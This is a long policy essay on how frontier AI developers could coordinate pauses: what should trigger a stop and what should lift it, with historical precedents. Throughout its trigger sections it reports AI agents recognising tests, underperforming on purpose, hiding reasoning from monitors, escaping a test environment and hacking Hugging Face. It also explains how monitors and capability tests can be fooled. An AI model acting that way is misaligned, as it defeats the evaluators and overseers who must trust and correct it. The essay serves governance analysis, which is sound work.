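Tabarrok's variant, the dominant assurance contract, deals with this by paying the signers if the contract fails. Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) gives the example of someone who would pay $80 towards a public good worth $100 to him. He gains $20 if enough others sign and collects a bonus if they don't. When everyone's signature is necessary, signing is his best choice whatever he expects the others to do. Cato Unbound reports that in a 2017 experiment by Cason and Zubrickas, such contracts increased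 the provision of public goods.

A government or foundation could offer developers a contract like this. If all of them preferred a joint pause, they would all sign and the sponsor would not have to pay the bonus. But if one developer preferred that everyone race, as Meta may, it would refuse, the pause would fail, and the sponsor would owe a bonus to all the others. Tabarrok's guarantee also assumes that the sponsor knows how much each party values the good. In his example with private valuations spread evenly over a range, a profit-seeking sponsor sets terms under which the contract succeeds only about half the time. A sponsor seeking a pause rather than a profit could offer better terms.

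The sponsor could instead require fewer signatures, so that one refusal doesn't prevent the pause. Each developer would then have a reason to hold out and let the others pause. Holding out is a worse problem among frontier developers than among people building a dike, because a developer that keeps racing also adds to the danger.

### The unilateralist's curse

Developers may also disagree about whether a step is dangerous at all. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group whose members all want what is best for everyone, and any of whom can take a given action alone. Each member estimates the action's value with some random error. A harmful action still happens if even one member mistakenly thinks it is good. The decision therefore rests with the most optimistic member, and the larger the group, the more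 optimistic that member is likely to be.

If each of N developers has a probability p of wrongly judging a harmful step to be safe, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With five developers and a 10 percent chance of error each, this is 41 percent. A binding majority vote would wrongly allow the step only if at least three of the five made the mistake, which would happen about 0.9 percent of the time. If each developer also has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging a safe step to be dangerous, the majority would block a safe step only about 0.9 percent of the time.

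Bostrom and colleagues note that voting reduces bias only if the members' biases are at least partly independent. Developers that use the same tests could all miss the same danger. To see how much this matters, suppose that each developer is still wrong 10 percent of the time, but that some of those errors come from a blind spot that misleads all five at once:

| Share of each developer's errors due to the common blind spot | At least one developer goes ahead | The majority wrongly approves |
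|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 0.9% |
| One tenth | 39% | 1.6% |
| Half | 28% | 5.1% |
| All | 10% | 10% |

Even a small shared blind spot nearly doubles the majority's error rate. If half the errors are shared, the vote is still much safer than letting each developer decide, but it is wrong about six times as often as it would be if errors were independent. If all the errors are shared, voting adds no safety.

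The choice of voters could itself bias the vote. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among those able to take a step leaves out people who could have developed the ability but decided the step was a bad idea. Frontier developers are the companies that thought frontier AI was worth building. This is a good reason to give outsiders some of the votes, particularly those who run their own tests.

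Without a vote, a careful developer could correct for the curse by asking why nobody else has gone ahead. In one version of the model with four members, each should act only if its estimate of the action's value is at least one standard deviation above zero. This rule requires every member to know how many others there are and to follow it too. A developer that expects its rivals to ignore the rule would have little reason to follow it.

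The curse also works in reverse when any one member can block a joint effort. If a pause needs all five developers, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly thinking it unnecessary, the pause fails 41 percent of the time. An assurance contract that requires every signature has this problem even if every signatory acts in good faith.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, objects that the historical record does not support a general rule against acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much progress came from dissidents whose contemporaries would have voted against them. But they argue that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that the curse may have done some good by offsetting a strong pressure to conform. Frontier developers, however, are mostly under competitive pressure to go ahead, so the curse adds to their existing bias instead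 of offsetting it.

### When everyone trusts a signal that is wrong

A public signal replaces several independent mistakes with one that everybody makes together. Morris and Shin show that people may rationally give such a signal more weight than its accuracy deserves. In their model, each person wants to act in line with the facts but also in line with what others do. Everyone has a private estimate of the facts and sees the same public one. Let α be the precision of the public estimate, β the precision of each private estimate, and r the importance of matching others, from 0 to 1. Precision here means the inverse of the variance of the error. The public estimate then gets a weight of

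α / (α + β(1 − r)).

If the two estimates are equally precise, someone who cared only about the facts would give the public one a weight of 50 percent. If r is 3/4, the weight is 80 percent. Private errors tend to cancel out across a large group, but an error in the public estimate moves everyone in the same direction. People also have less reason to pay for private information when they give it so little weight. A developer whose own tests looked alarming might resume work because an agency had announced that doing so was safe, and might eventually stop spending much on tests.

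Svensson (2006), in *Social Value of Public Information*, replies that in this model, making the public estimate more precise does harm only if matching others matters more than getting the facts right and the public estimate is less than one eighth as precise as a private one. He thinks this is very unlikely for central banks, which have far more resources for analysing the economy than any private person. An AI agency would be in a weaker position because it would depend on developers for access to their models. But if all five developers gave it their test results and the errors in those results were independent, its estimate could be five times as precise as any one developer's.

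In *Social Value of Public Information*, Morris, Shin and Tong accept Svensson's conclusions but point out that the standard is higher when the question is whether to issue a public signal at all. The public estimate must then be at least 2r − 1 times as precise as a private one, which is half as precise if r is 3/4 and 90 percent as precise if r is 0.95. The higher figure is probably closer to the situation of developers deciding whether to pause, because they care a lot about what their rivals will do. Morris and colleagues also show that if the public and private estimates share errors, a more precise public signal can be worse than a less precise one. An agency that relied on the developers' own tests would run this risk.

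However, the model leaves out the main benefit of a stop signal. Morris and Shin treat matching others as a zero-sum contest, so coordination adds nothing to the total payoff. In the assurance game, two developers that pause together earn 8 between them, compared with 4 if both race. A somewhat inaccurate signal could therefore be worth having, as long as the losses from its mistakes are smaller than the gains from coordination.

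*Optimal Degree of Public Information Dissemination* (Cornand and Heinemann, 2008) argues that an authority should always make its information as precise as it can, but should sometimes give it to only some people. Their summary for policymakers, *Can central banks talk too much*, recommends telling everyone if the information is at least twice as precise as what people have privately. An agency with a vague worry about a new training method could follow this advice by warning a few developers in confidence. The warning could not coordinate a pause, but it would not set off a mistaken one. The agency could keep public stop signals for dangers it had good evidence of.

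Cornand and Heinemann (2006), in *Limited Degree of Publicity and Over-Reaction during Speculative Episodes*, report that experimental subjects overreact to announcements, but by less than models with full common knowledge predict. A model in which an announcement reaches only part of its audience seems to fit the subjects' behaviour better. If developers similarly doubted that their rivals were paying attention, a mistaken signal would do less damage, but developers would also be less likely to stop when a signal was justified.

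## What should trigger a stop, and what should lift it

If every developer follows the same signal, a wrong signal will make them all stop or resume by mistake, so the choice of trigger matters a lot. Five kinds of trigger have serious backers or obvious appeal: a dangerous capability, a ceiling on training compute, a serious incident, a waiting period after each new model, and the loss of people's ability to monitor what a model is doing.

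### A measured dangerous capability

The most direct trigger is a test result. Someone decides in advance which capabilities require extra safeguards, tests each new model for them, and calls a stop if a model has one without those safeguards. According to Diario TI, Amodei's version would block the training or deployment of models that cross certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

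Rodriguez likes this approach because the delay lasts only as long as the problem does. A company loses almost no time if it can show its model is safe, but waits years if the model has a problem that takes that long to fix. Some triggers are easy to define. A model either can or can't find unknown security flaws in software that billions of people use, and OpenAI's Astra could. It is harder to say whether the ability to break into one company's network should trigger a stop.

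The main problem with tests is that models can recognise them. Rodriguez says Astra could tell it was being tested around half the time. Researchers have also caught models deliberately doing badly when a high score would have kept them from deployment, so a low score may mean only that the model held back.

### Perplexity as a measure of capability

OpenAI wants developers to track a number that depends less on how a model behaves in tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made the case on 22 November in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and pretraining teaches them to predict the next token. Perplexity measures how well a model does this on text held back from its training. If the model gave probabilities p₁ to p_N to the N tokens that actually came next, its log-perplexity is

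L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N),

and its perplexity is e^L. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower scores are better.

Pachocki published OpenAI's log-perplexity scores on a fixed sample of the company's own code, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). The last two columns below convert these scores, assuming natural logarithms.

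| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| The model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | 50% |

He proposes that developers commit to a common limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross it until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. He did not say what the limit should be, and Exame points out that the 0.68–0.70 range is an extrapolation, not his proposed ceiling. OpenAI took up the idea in its 30 November statement, which made monitorability the test for passing the first threshold. It didn't give a number either, so no model can set off this trigger until someone specifies one.

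Perplexity has an advantage over tests for particular dangers because nobody has to guess the danger in advance. Pachocki says he doesn't know what capabilities will appear in the next range and that OpenAI may not be testing for them. A developer can also measure perplexity during pretraining, before anyone uses the model.

But a perplexity trigger misses improvements made after pretraining. The blogger Zvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, although they came almost three years apart. In that time OpenAI had taught its models to reason through problems step by step, which greatly increased what they could do, and the trigger would have registered hardly any of that increase.

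Scores are also hard to compare between companies, which use different test texts and divide text into tokens differently. Microsoft could report a comparable score, 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, only because it uses OpenAI's tokens and had access to OpenAI's test text. If every developer had that text, a developer could train on it to improve its score, or deliberately do worse on it to stay under the limit. An adjudicator would probably have to keep the text secret and run the measurements itself.

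Choosing the number is difficult too. Nobody can predict text perfectly, so scores have a floor above zero, and Pachocki doesn't know where it is. Near the floor, a small improvement in the score may represent a large gain in intelligence.

### A ceiling on training compute

Training compute is the total amount of calculation used to train a model. A regulator can estimate it before a run starts from the number of chips, their speed and the planned length of the run. Leaked data suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 chips for 90 to 100 days, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. A stop triggered by compute could therefore come before a dangerous model exists, and it would not depend on the model's behaviour. Rodriguez describes a version in which governments would cap the compute a company may use to train a single model and raise the cap slowly,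 though she does not suggest a figure.

A compute cap becomes less strict over time because developers keep getting more out of the same amount of compute. If governments doubled the cap each year while training became three times as efficient, the effect would be the same as a sixfold increase in compute with no gain in efficiency. GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than its predecessor, so a cap at the predecessor's level would not have stopped it. For this reason, an employee of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, prefers perplexity to compute. Zvi quotes the employee, who was writing in a personal capacity.

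Compute may be more useful for deciding who should be part of a pause. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that rules tied to a model's training compute may quickly become outdated, partly because a model's abilities increasingly depend on the software around it and the computing power used to run it. The paper proposes regulating the large companies that develop frontier AI instead of particular models.

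### A serious incident

An incident trigger sets off a stop after something has gone wrong, such as a model breaking out of its test environment. Its advantage is that developers can't easily dismiss the danger as hypothetical.

METR's proposal for independent investigations could support such a trigger. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outsiders to establish what happened when AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) seriously misbehave. The investigators would also look for the cause in the model's training and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would address it. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. A rule could keep the relevant work on hold until the investigators finish.

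Someone would have to decide which incidents should trigger a stop. OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of cases of agents acting out of bounds, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). If every such case counted, the stop might never end, but waiting for mass harm would make it too late to prevent that harm.

Incidents also tend to become public late. After an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal, Google disclosed in September that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Anthropic announced in July that it had reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. Often only the developer can find an incident, and it has good commercial reasons not to search thoroughly.

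### A waiting period

Under Amodei's proposal, a significantly more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before it could help build later ones, even if no one had found a danger. The wait would also limit how often AI could speed up its own development. Even if training took no time, a 90-day wait would allow only about four such steps a year.

Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself. That version would allow 26. Work on security and alignment can begin as soon as the company approves a model for internal use, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. Amodei admits that 14 days is much less than he wants from the law.

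In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) finds the offer grossly inadequate. He supposes that after six more generations of Claude, Anthropic could no longer stop its AI. Six waits of 14 days would then delay that point by 84 days, and Amodei's proposed law would delay it by 360 to 540 days. Häggström thinks a company on track to destroy the world should delay that outcome whatever its rivals do.

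Even 84 days overestimates the delay, because Häggström assumes that no progress happens during the wait, while Anthropic can continue its capability research with the previous model. If the new model makes research k times as fast as the old one did, a wait of w days delays research by only w(1 − 1/k) days. When k is 2, a 14-day wait delays research by seven days, and six such waits delay it by 42 days.

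At present, the wait probably delays research even less. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. That speedup comes from all the AI help combined, so one new model probably makes research less than twice as fast as its predecessor did. The wait would delay research more if each new model increased its speed by more.

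A waiting period's main flaw is that it ends on a set date, even if no one has learned whether the model is safe. Amodei's version would let an agency extend the wait, but Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI still considers it "too fast", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. A developer might also avoid the wait by making many improvements that are each too small to count as significant.

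### Loss of the ability to monitor

Developers monitor their models partly by reading the chain of thought, a written log of the model's reasoning. Under a monitoring trigger, development would stop when checks like this no longer work. Losing these checks is close to what people fear, since a very capable model might be acceptable if its developer could reliably see what it was doing, while a weaker model might be unacceptable without that visibility.

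OpenAI has not explained how it would measure monitorability. Testers could, for example, have models attempt forbidden actions and count how many the monitors detect. A rule might require a stop if the monitors detected fewer than 95 out of 100.

The count would cover only the kinds of misbehaviour testers had thought of, and a model that hides its reasoning well looks much like one with nothing to hide. Rodriguez reports that Astra wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. That drop was at least a visible warning, but a developer under pressure to pass could train its model to write full and reassuring explanations, which might improve the score without helping anyone understand the model better.

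### Which triggers would have caught the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. This happened during cybersecurity evaluations with reduced safeguards, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). An internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol was mainly responsible. Exame reports that about 1,200 agents communicated through an unauthorised channel and about 700 took part in the attack.

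The behaviour had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI then missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments. Hugging Face detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

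| Trigger | Would it have fired? | When? |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability | Probably, if hacking ability counted | During the evaluations, unless someone had tested the model earlier |
| Compute ceiling | Not if it allowed models as large as GPT-5.6 Sol | Never |
| Serious incident | Yes | Mid-July for the break-in; before July if earlier escapes counted and OpenAI had acted on them |
| Waiting period | No, because it restricts capability research and not security tests | Never |
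| Loss of monitoring | Yes, if the rule required monitors to be running | Before the evaluations began |

The capability trigger would have been hard to apply here because the attack happened while OpenAI was measuring the capability. Testers may have to reduce a model's safeguards to find out what it can do, so a dangerous test needs strong containment before it starts. A perplexity limit might not have helped either. Microsoft put the GPT-5.6 Sol base model in the same range as its own score of 0.819. If the internal model's score was similar, a limit of 0.70 would not have triggered a stop.

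The incident trigger would have depended on OpenAI knowing what its agents had done. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, says the company discovered it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned they had already been revoked. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, by one of the outside investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last. If it was the last, relying on another incident to trigger a stop would be a mistake.

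A monitoring trigger could have prevented the attack, but only if it covered whether OpenAI was monitoring its agents as well as whether it could. The company's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the guardrails OpenAI uses in production would have detected the incident as unsafe. If that is right, OpenAI had the means to monitor these agents and didn't use them, so a rule that required a stop only if monitoring was impossible would not have been triggered.

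### False alarms and missed dangers

Even an accurate test can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 2 percent of new models are dangerous, and a test detects 90 percent of the dangerous ones but also flags 5 percent of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, 20 are dangerous, and the test flags 18 of them. It also flags 49 of the 980 safe models. Only 18 of the 67 alarms, about 27 percent, are real.

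This is because safe models are much more common than dangerous ones. If 20 percent of models were dangerous, 82 percent of the same test's alarms would be real. A test that seems to raise too many false alarms today could therefore become more reliable as dangerous models become more common.

With 49 false alarms for every 18 real ones, stopping at every alarm is worthwhile if a missed danger does more than about 2.7 times as much harm as a false stop. A false stop costs developers revenue, delays useful products and may help rivals who haven't stopped. Those losses are small compared with a catastrophe, but false stops also make developers less likely to heed the next signal, or to expect their rivals to heed it.

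A second test helps with this. If its errors are independent of the first test's, about 87 percent of the models that fail both are dangerous. But requiring a model to fail both tests means missing about four of the 20 dangerous models instead of two. A sensible rule might be a short stop after one failed test and a longer one after two. If the two tests tend to make the same errors, the second adds much less.

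Models that recognise tests change these numbers in an important way. Suppose that half of the dangerous models that the test would otherwise catch recognise it and hide the danger. The test now detects nine of the 20 dangerous models and misses 11:

| | Dangerous share of flagged models | Dangerous share of models that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Models can't recognise the test | 27% | 0.2% |
| Half of those it would catch recognise it and hide | 16% | 1.2% |

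Test recognition weakens go signals more than stop signals. An alarm is still informative, since a flagged model is about eight times as likely to be dangerous as an untested one. But a pass is much less informative than before, because it lowers the chance of danger only from 2 percent to 1.2 percent.

### Continue unless stopped, or stop unless cleared

A trigger also needs a default for when the evidence is unclear. Work could continue unless someone shows it is dangerous, or stop unless someone shows it is safe.

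Anthropic's leaked draft bill uses the more permissive default. Under it, the Commerce Department would ask a federal court to block a model with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards, backed by an independent evaluator's assessment. Zvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes the company's head of federal affairs explaining this process. OpenAI's proposal would instead put the burden on developers once they reached a threshold.

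Developers could try to meet that burden with a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) notes that the aviation and nuclear power industries already use them.

The defaults lead to different decisions when a model's safety is uncertain. OpenAI could release Astra even though its outside testers couldn't tell whether it was safe. A rule requiring clearance would have kept it off the market. The default also affects how hard developers look for evidence. A developer gains from not knowing if work continues unless someone proves danger. Requiring clearance gives the developer a reason to pay for safety research, but also to exaggerate the results.

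In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, Ball opposes a licensing system because he thinks the risks of AI are too broad for one body to handle, industry or its opponents could put political pressure on it, and licensing would concentrate too much power. The breadth of the risks is a better argument against licensing every use of AI than against requiring a few companies to get clearance at a few thresholds, but the worry about political pressure applies to both.

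Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project have a more basic objection. According to Common Dreams, they argue that nobody knows how to determine reliably what dangers a model may pose, so case-by-case approval could let companies continue dangerous development with official approval. The calculation above supports their argument, at least for tests that models can recognise. But an agency could refuse clearance whenever it was unsure, which would make the rule almost a ban.

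That ban could last for years. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases?*, a forum post, reports expert views that comprehensive safety cases for catastrophic risks are unlikely for at least four years. *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* argues that a strong safety case for very powerful AI would probably require the highest of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) finds significant limitations in how alignment researchers have adapted safety cases from other industries. People who think the next models could be catastrophic may welcome a delay of several years, but for those who think the danger is remote, it is the strongest reason to prefer the other default.

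A mixed rule would let work below a threshold continue unless it was stopped, and require clearance for work above it. OpenAI's proposal could work this way, but it gives no number for the threshold, and its effect would depend on that number. A low threshold would put most frontier work on hold until developers could show that it was safe, while a high one would change nothing for now.

### Why lifting conditions are harder to write

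Lifting a stop should take more evidence than triggering one, since a single bad result can justify a stop. To be 95 percent confident that a model misbehaves in fewer than one run in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 runs without a single failure. Smaller samples can easily miss rare failures. A random sample of 10,000 of the 141,000 runs in Anthropic's review would have had an 80 percent chance of missing all three of Claude's break-ins, assuming each took one run and the runs were otherwise alike. Clean runs are also weak evidence if the model knew it was being tested.

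A lifting condition may also depend on a solution nobody has found, whereas a trigger can refer to something people already know how to observe. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to the systems that monitor chains of thought. It is hard to specify what such a successor must achieve before anyone knows how it would work.

After an incident, people also need to know the cause before they can judge whether the developer has fixed it. In the Hugging Face case, three outside investigators worked at OpenAI for a total of six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. The behaviour dated from May, so anyone relying on this investigation to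 give a go signal would still have had to take OpenAI's word for how it began.

The US government's action against Fable 5 in June shows how a lifting condition can go wrong. The administration initially said the model could return once Anthropic closed the way around its safeguards. Zvi, in *AI #173*, considered this impossible, because a model that is good at securing code is also good at finding weaknesses in it. The government eventually negotiated broader terms with Anthropic and lifted the restrictions on that basis. If several companies had been waiting for the original condition to be met, they could not have predicted when they would be able to resume.

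A condition can also be easy to check but measure the wrong thing. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulations are in place. Anyone could tell whether regulations had passed, but Congress could pass weak ones while models remained dangerous, or fail to agree on any even after researchers had made them safe.

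### When nobody sets a lifting condition

Without a condition for lifting it, a pause lasts until somebody decides it has gone on long enough. OpenAI says it paused work on its most capable models in September to improve safety and security, but its account gives no measurable standard for resuming. Zvi reports in *AI #195* that the company had released GPT-6.2 Astra by 19 November. OpenAI may have done everything necessary by then, but a rival would have had no standard for judging whether it had.

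Agreed conditions for lifting a pause matter more when several developers pause together than when one pauses alone. Without them, each developer would have to guess whether a rival that resumed had finished its safety work or lost patience. In the assurance game, a one-in-three chance that the rival has restarted is enough to make restarting worthwhile. Developers may also refuse to join a pause with no clear end, because they can't estimate what it will cost them.

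A fixed end date solves both problems, but the pause may end while the model is still dangerous. An adjudicator could have the power to extend the pause, as Amodei suggests for his waiting period, or could be required to review the evidence by a set date while the pause stays in force. The choice matters most if the adjudicator can't reach a decision, because a pause that expires automatically would then end, while one that needs clearance would continue.

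## How stop signals work in other fields

Biologists, nuclear powers, health officials, stock exchanges and aviation regulators have all used some kind of stop signal, though nobody has yet called a coordinated pause in AI development. The questions worth asking about each case are who decided, on what evidence and how fast, who obeyed and why, and how the stop ended.

### The recombinant DNA pause

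In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow the result in bacteria. The usual host, *E. coli*, also lives in the human gut, and some scientists feared creating bacteria that resisted antibiotics or caused cancer. After participants at a June 1973 conference warned of the risks, the US National Academy of Sciences asked the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg for advice.

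Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and eight colleagues replied on 26 July 1974 with an open letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. They asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment. One gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They admitted that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They wanted the deferral to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards or found ways to contain them, and they asked for an international meeting early the next year.

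Many scientists protested the letter asking them to halt some recombinant DNA experiments, but everyone complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, also says that everyone complied, though he is hardly a neutral witness. He thinks the public trusted the scientists because those raising the alarm had the most to lose from a halt. The field was small, and signatories had described the letter at meetings in Belgium and New York State weeks before it appeared, so many of the scientists it affected knew that their rivals had heard the same request. Most American laboratories in the field also depended on the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which could withhold their funding.

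Some Europeans suspected that the Americans would use the moratorium to get ahead. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) quotes a Swiss laboratory director who had heard a colleague say that the Americans were setting up a "closed shop" to explore their early results while the moratorium kept others out. The suspicion had some basis. In November 1974 Stanford applied for a patent on gene cloning on behalf of Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had both signed the letter calling for the moratorium. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, Berg worried that publicity about the patent might derail the safety discussions, but few researchers learned of it before the pause ended.

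About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, with lawyers and 16 journalists present. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) reported in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that most work should go ahead, with containment matched to the estimated risk. A few experiments stayed on hold, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous organisms. This partial go signal came seven months after the stop. On 23 June 1976, NIH replaced the conference's recommendations with stricter guidelines that bound its own laboratories, grantees and contractors (NIH, 1976).

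The scientists could test whether they had met the condition for lifting their pause. They realised at Asilomar that they could breed bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. One grade of containment under the guidelines required strains in which only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside. AI researchers have no comparable way to build a model that is useful for research but would be crippled if it escaped.

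After work resumed, The Harvard Crimson (1977) reported that University of California researchers had broken the rules by putting the rat insulin gene into bacteria not certified for such experiments. The researchers said they destroyed the material when they realised their mistake. A Harvard group doing similar work was moving much more slowly. Congress considered twelve bills between 1976 and 1979 but passed none, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. Federal agencies used their existing powers to make the few private laboratories follow the guidelines. NIH eased the guidelines in 1979, after experiments with *E. coli* had caused no harm.

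Private companies do most frontier AI work, whereas most of the biologists at Asilomar worked in public institutions, as Quartz's *The Asilomar genetics conference offers hints for AI ethics* points out. Berg doubted that his model would work for later disputes because he thought economic self-interest and conflicting values had made them harder to settle. AI developers also have more to gain from secrecy than the biologists did. A biologist who broke the pause could gain little scientific credit without publishing, and publishing would expose the breach, but an AI developer can profit from a model that outsiders never see.

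### The nuclear test moratorium

In 1958 only the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had nuclear weapons, and each government decided for itself whether to stop testing them. The Soviet Union announced a suspension in March, just after finishing a series of tests, but the other two kept testing and it resumed in September. In August, scientists from both blocs concluded that a network of monitoring posts could detect violations of a ban. President Eisenhower then offered to stop testing for a year from 31 October, when treaty negotiations would begin, if the Soviet Union did the same.

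Announcing the date of the 1958 nuclear test moratorium in advance led to a rush of tests. The United States carried out 77 that year, 37 of them in the last seven weeks before the deadline, and the Soviet Union carried out 36. AI developers with notice of a pause would have the same reason to hurry a training run.

The Soviet Union tested twice more in the first days of November. Eisenhower said this released the United States from its promise, but he did not resume testing. The three powers then refrained from testing for almost 34 months, without a treaty or inspectors. Each expected the others to resume if it did. Each could detect large atmospheric explosions from far away by their fallout and pressure waves. Underground tests were hard to tell from earthquakes, and the negotiators never agreed on how to inspect the doubtful cases.

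Eisenhower let the formal commitment lapse at the end of 1959, promising only to give notice before any new test. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said his country would not test unless the Western powers did. France, which had made no such commitment, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. At the end of August 1961, with tension high over Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and did so on 1 September. It carried out 57 tests that year, including a 50-megaton explosion, the largest in history.

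A programme of that size takes months to prepare, so the Soviet Union must have been getting ready while the moratorium was still in force. The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks but was not ready to test in the atmosphere until April 1962. An AI developer could likewise use a pause to prepare, by buying chips and designing its next training run. In 1963 the three powers signed a treaty that banned tests everywhere except underground, where they had been unable to agree on verification.

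The moratorium is an encouraging precedent for AI in one way, since rivals who deeply distrusted each other held back for nearly three years. But no instrument can detect a training run from another continent. The three powers also kept the weapons they already had, so each could still deter the others if the moratorium failed. A developer that paused while slightly behind might have no such protection. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites Boudreaux's argument that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one nation's advantage. The usual example is the Baruch Plan, a failed American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy. The European biologists had a milder version of the same complaint.

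### International health emergencies

The World Health Organization (WHO) has a standing procedure for raising an alarm. Under the International Health Regulations, a treaty with 196 parties in 2014, the Director-General can declare a public health emergency of international concern. Such an emergency is an extraordinary event that threatens other countries through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response. The Director-General makes the decision after hearing advice from a committee of outside experts. In July 2022, Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared an emergency over mpox although nine committee members opposed it and six supported it.

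A declaration comes with temporary recommendations, which expire after three months unless the Director-General renews them. The recommendations are not binding, although the treaty is, and WHO cannot punish a government that ignores them.

WHO announced the Ebola outbreak in Guinea on 23 March 2014. The charity Médecins Sans Frontières, which was treating patients, warned in June that the epidemic was out of control. The Director-General, Margaret Chan, first convened the committee in August and declared an emergency on 8 August, 138 days after the announcement. By then the affected countries had reported 1,711 cases and 932 deaths. Internal emails that became public in 2015 showed that in June WHO officials had discussed declaring an emergency and worried that it would antagonise the affected countries and damage their economies. An independent panel called the delay unjustifiable and recommended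 an intermediate level of alert, which would let officials raise concern without declaring a full emergency.

The World Health Organization's emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020 to discuss the new coronavirus in China. It split almost evenly on whether to advise declaring an emergency, and the director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, did not declare one. He reconvened the committee a week later, when 18 other countries had cases. This time it advised a declaration, and he made one the same day, 30 January. A later independent panel thought he could have done so at the first meeting, but it was at least as critical of governments, many of which did little throughout February.

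Other governments did more than WHO advised. WHO recommended against restrictions on travel and trade, but the United States announced the next day that it would bar most foreigners who had recently been in China, and many other countries also imposed restrictions. Dozens had likewise restricted travellers from West Africa in 2014. Governments understood these signals but put their own voters or economies first.

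The comparison with AI is loose. When WHO declares a health emergency, it mainly asks governments to start doing things, such as testing travellers and preparing hospitals. AI developers also own their models and earn money by making them more capable, whereas nobody has that stake in a virus. WHO's dependence on others for information is a closer match. It needs the cooperation of the country with the outbreak, which has good reason to play the outbreak down, just as an AI adjudicator would need test results from the developer it might have to stop.

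### Trading halts

US stock exchanges need no committee. After the crash of October 1987, when the Dow Jones index fell by almost 23 percent in a day, they adopted automatic halts, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates them, approved the current version in 2012. The trigger is a fall in the S&P 500 index from the previous day's close:

- a fall of 7 percent stops trading for 15 minutes;
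- a fall of 13 percent stops it for another 15 minutes;
- a fall of 20 percent stops it for the rest of the day.

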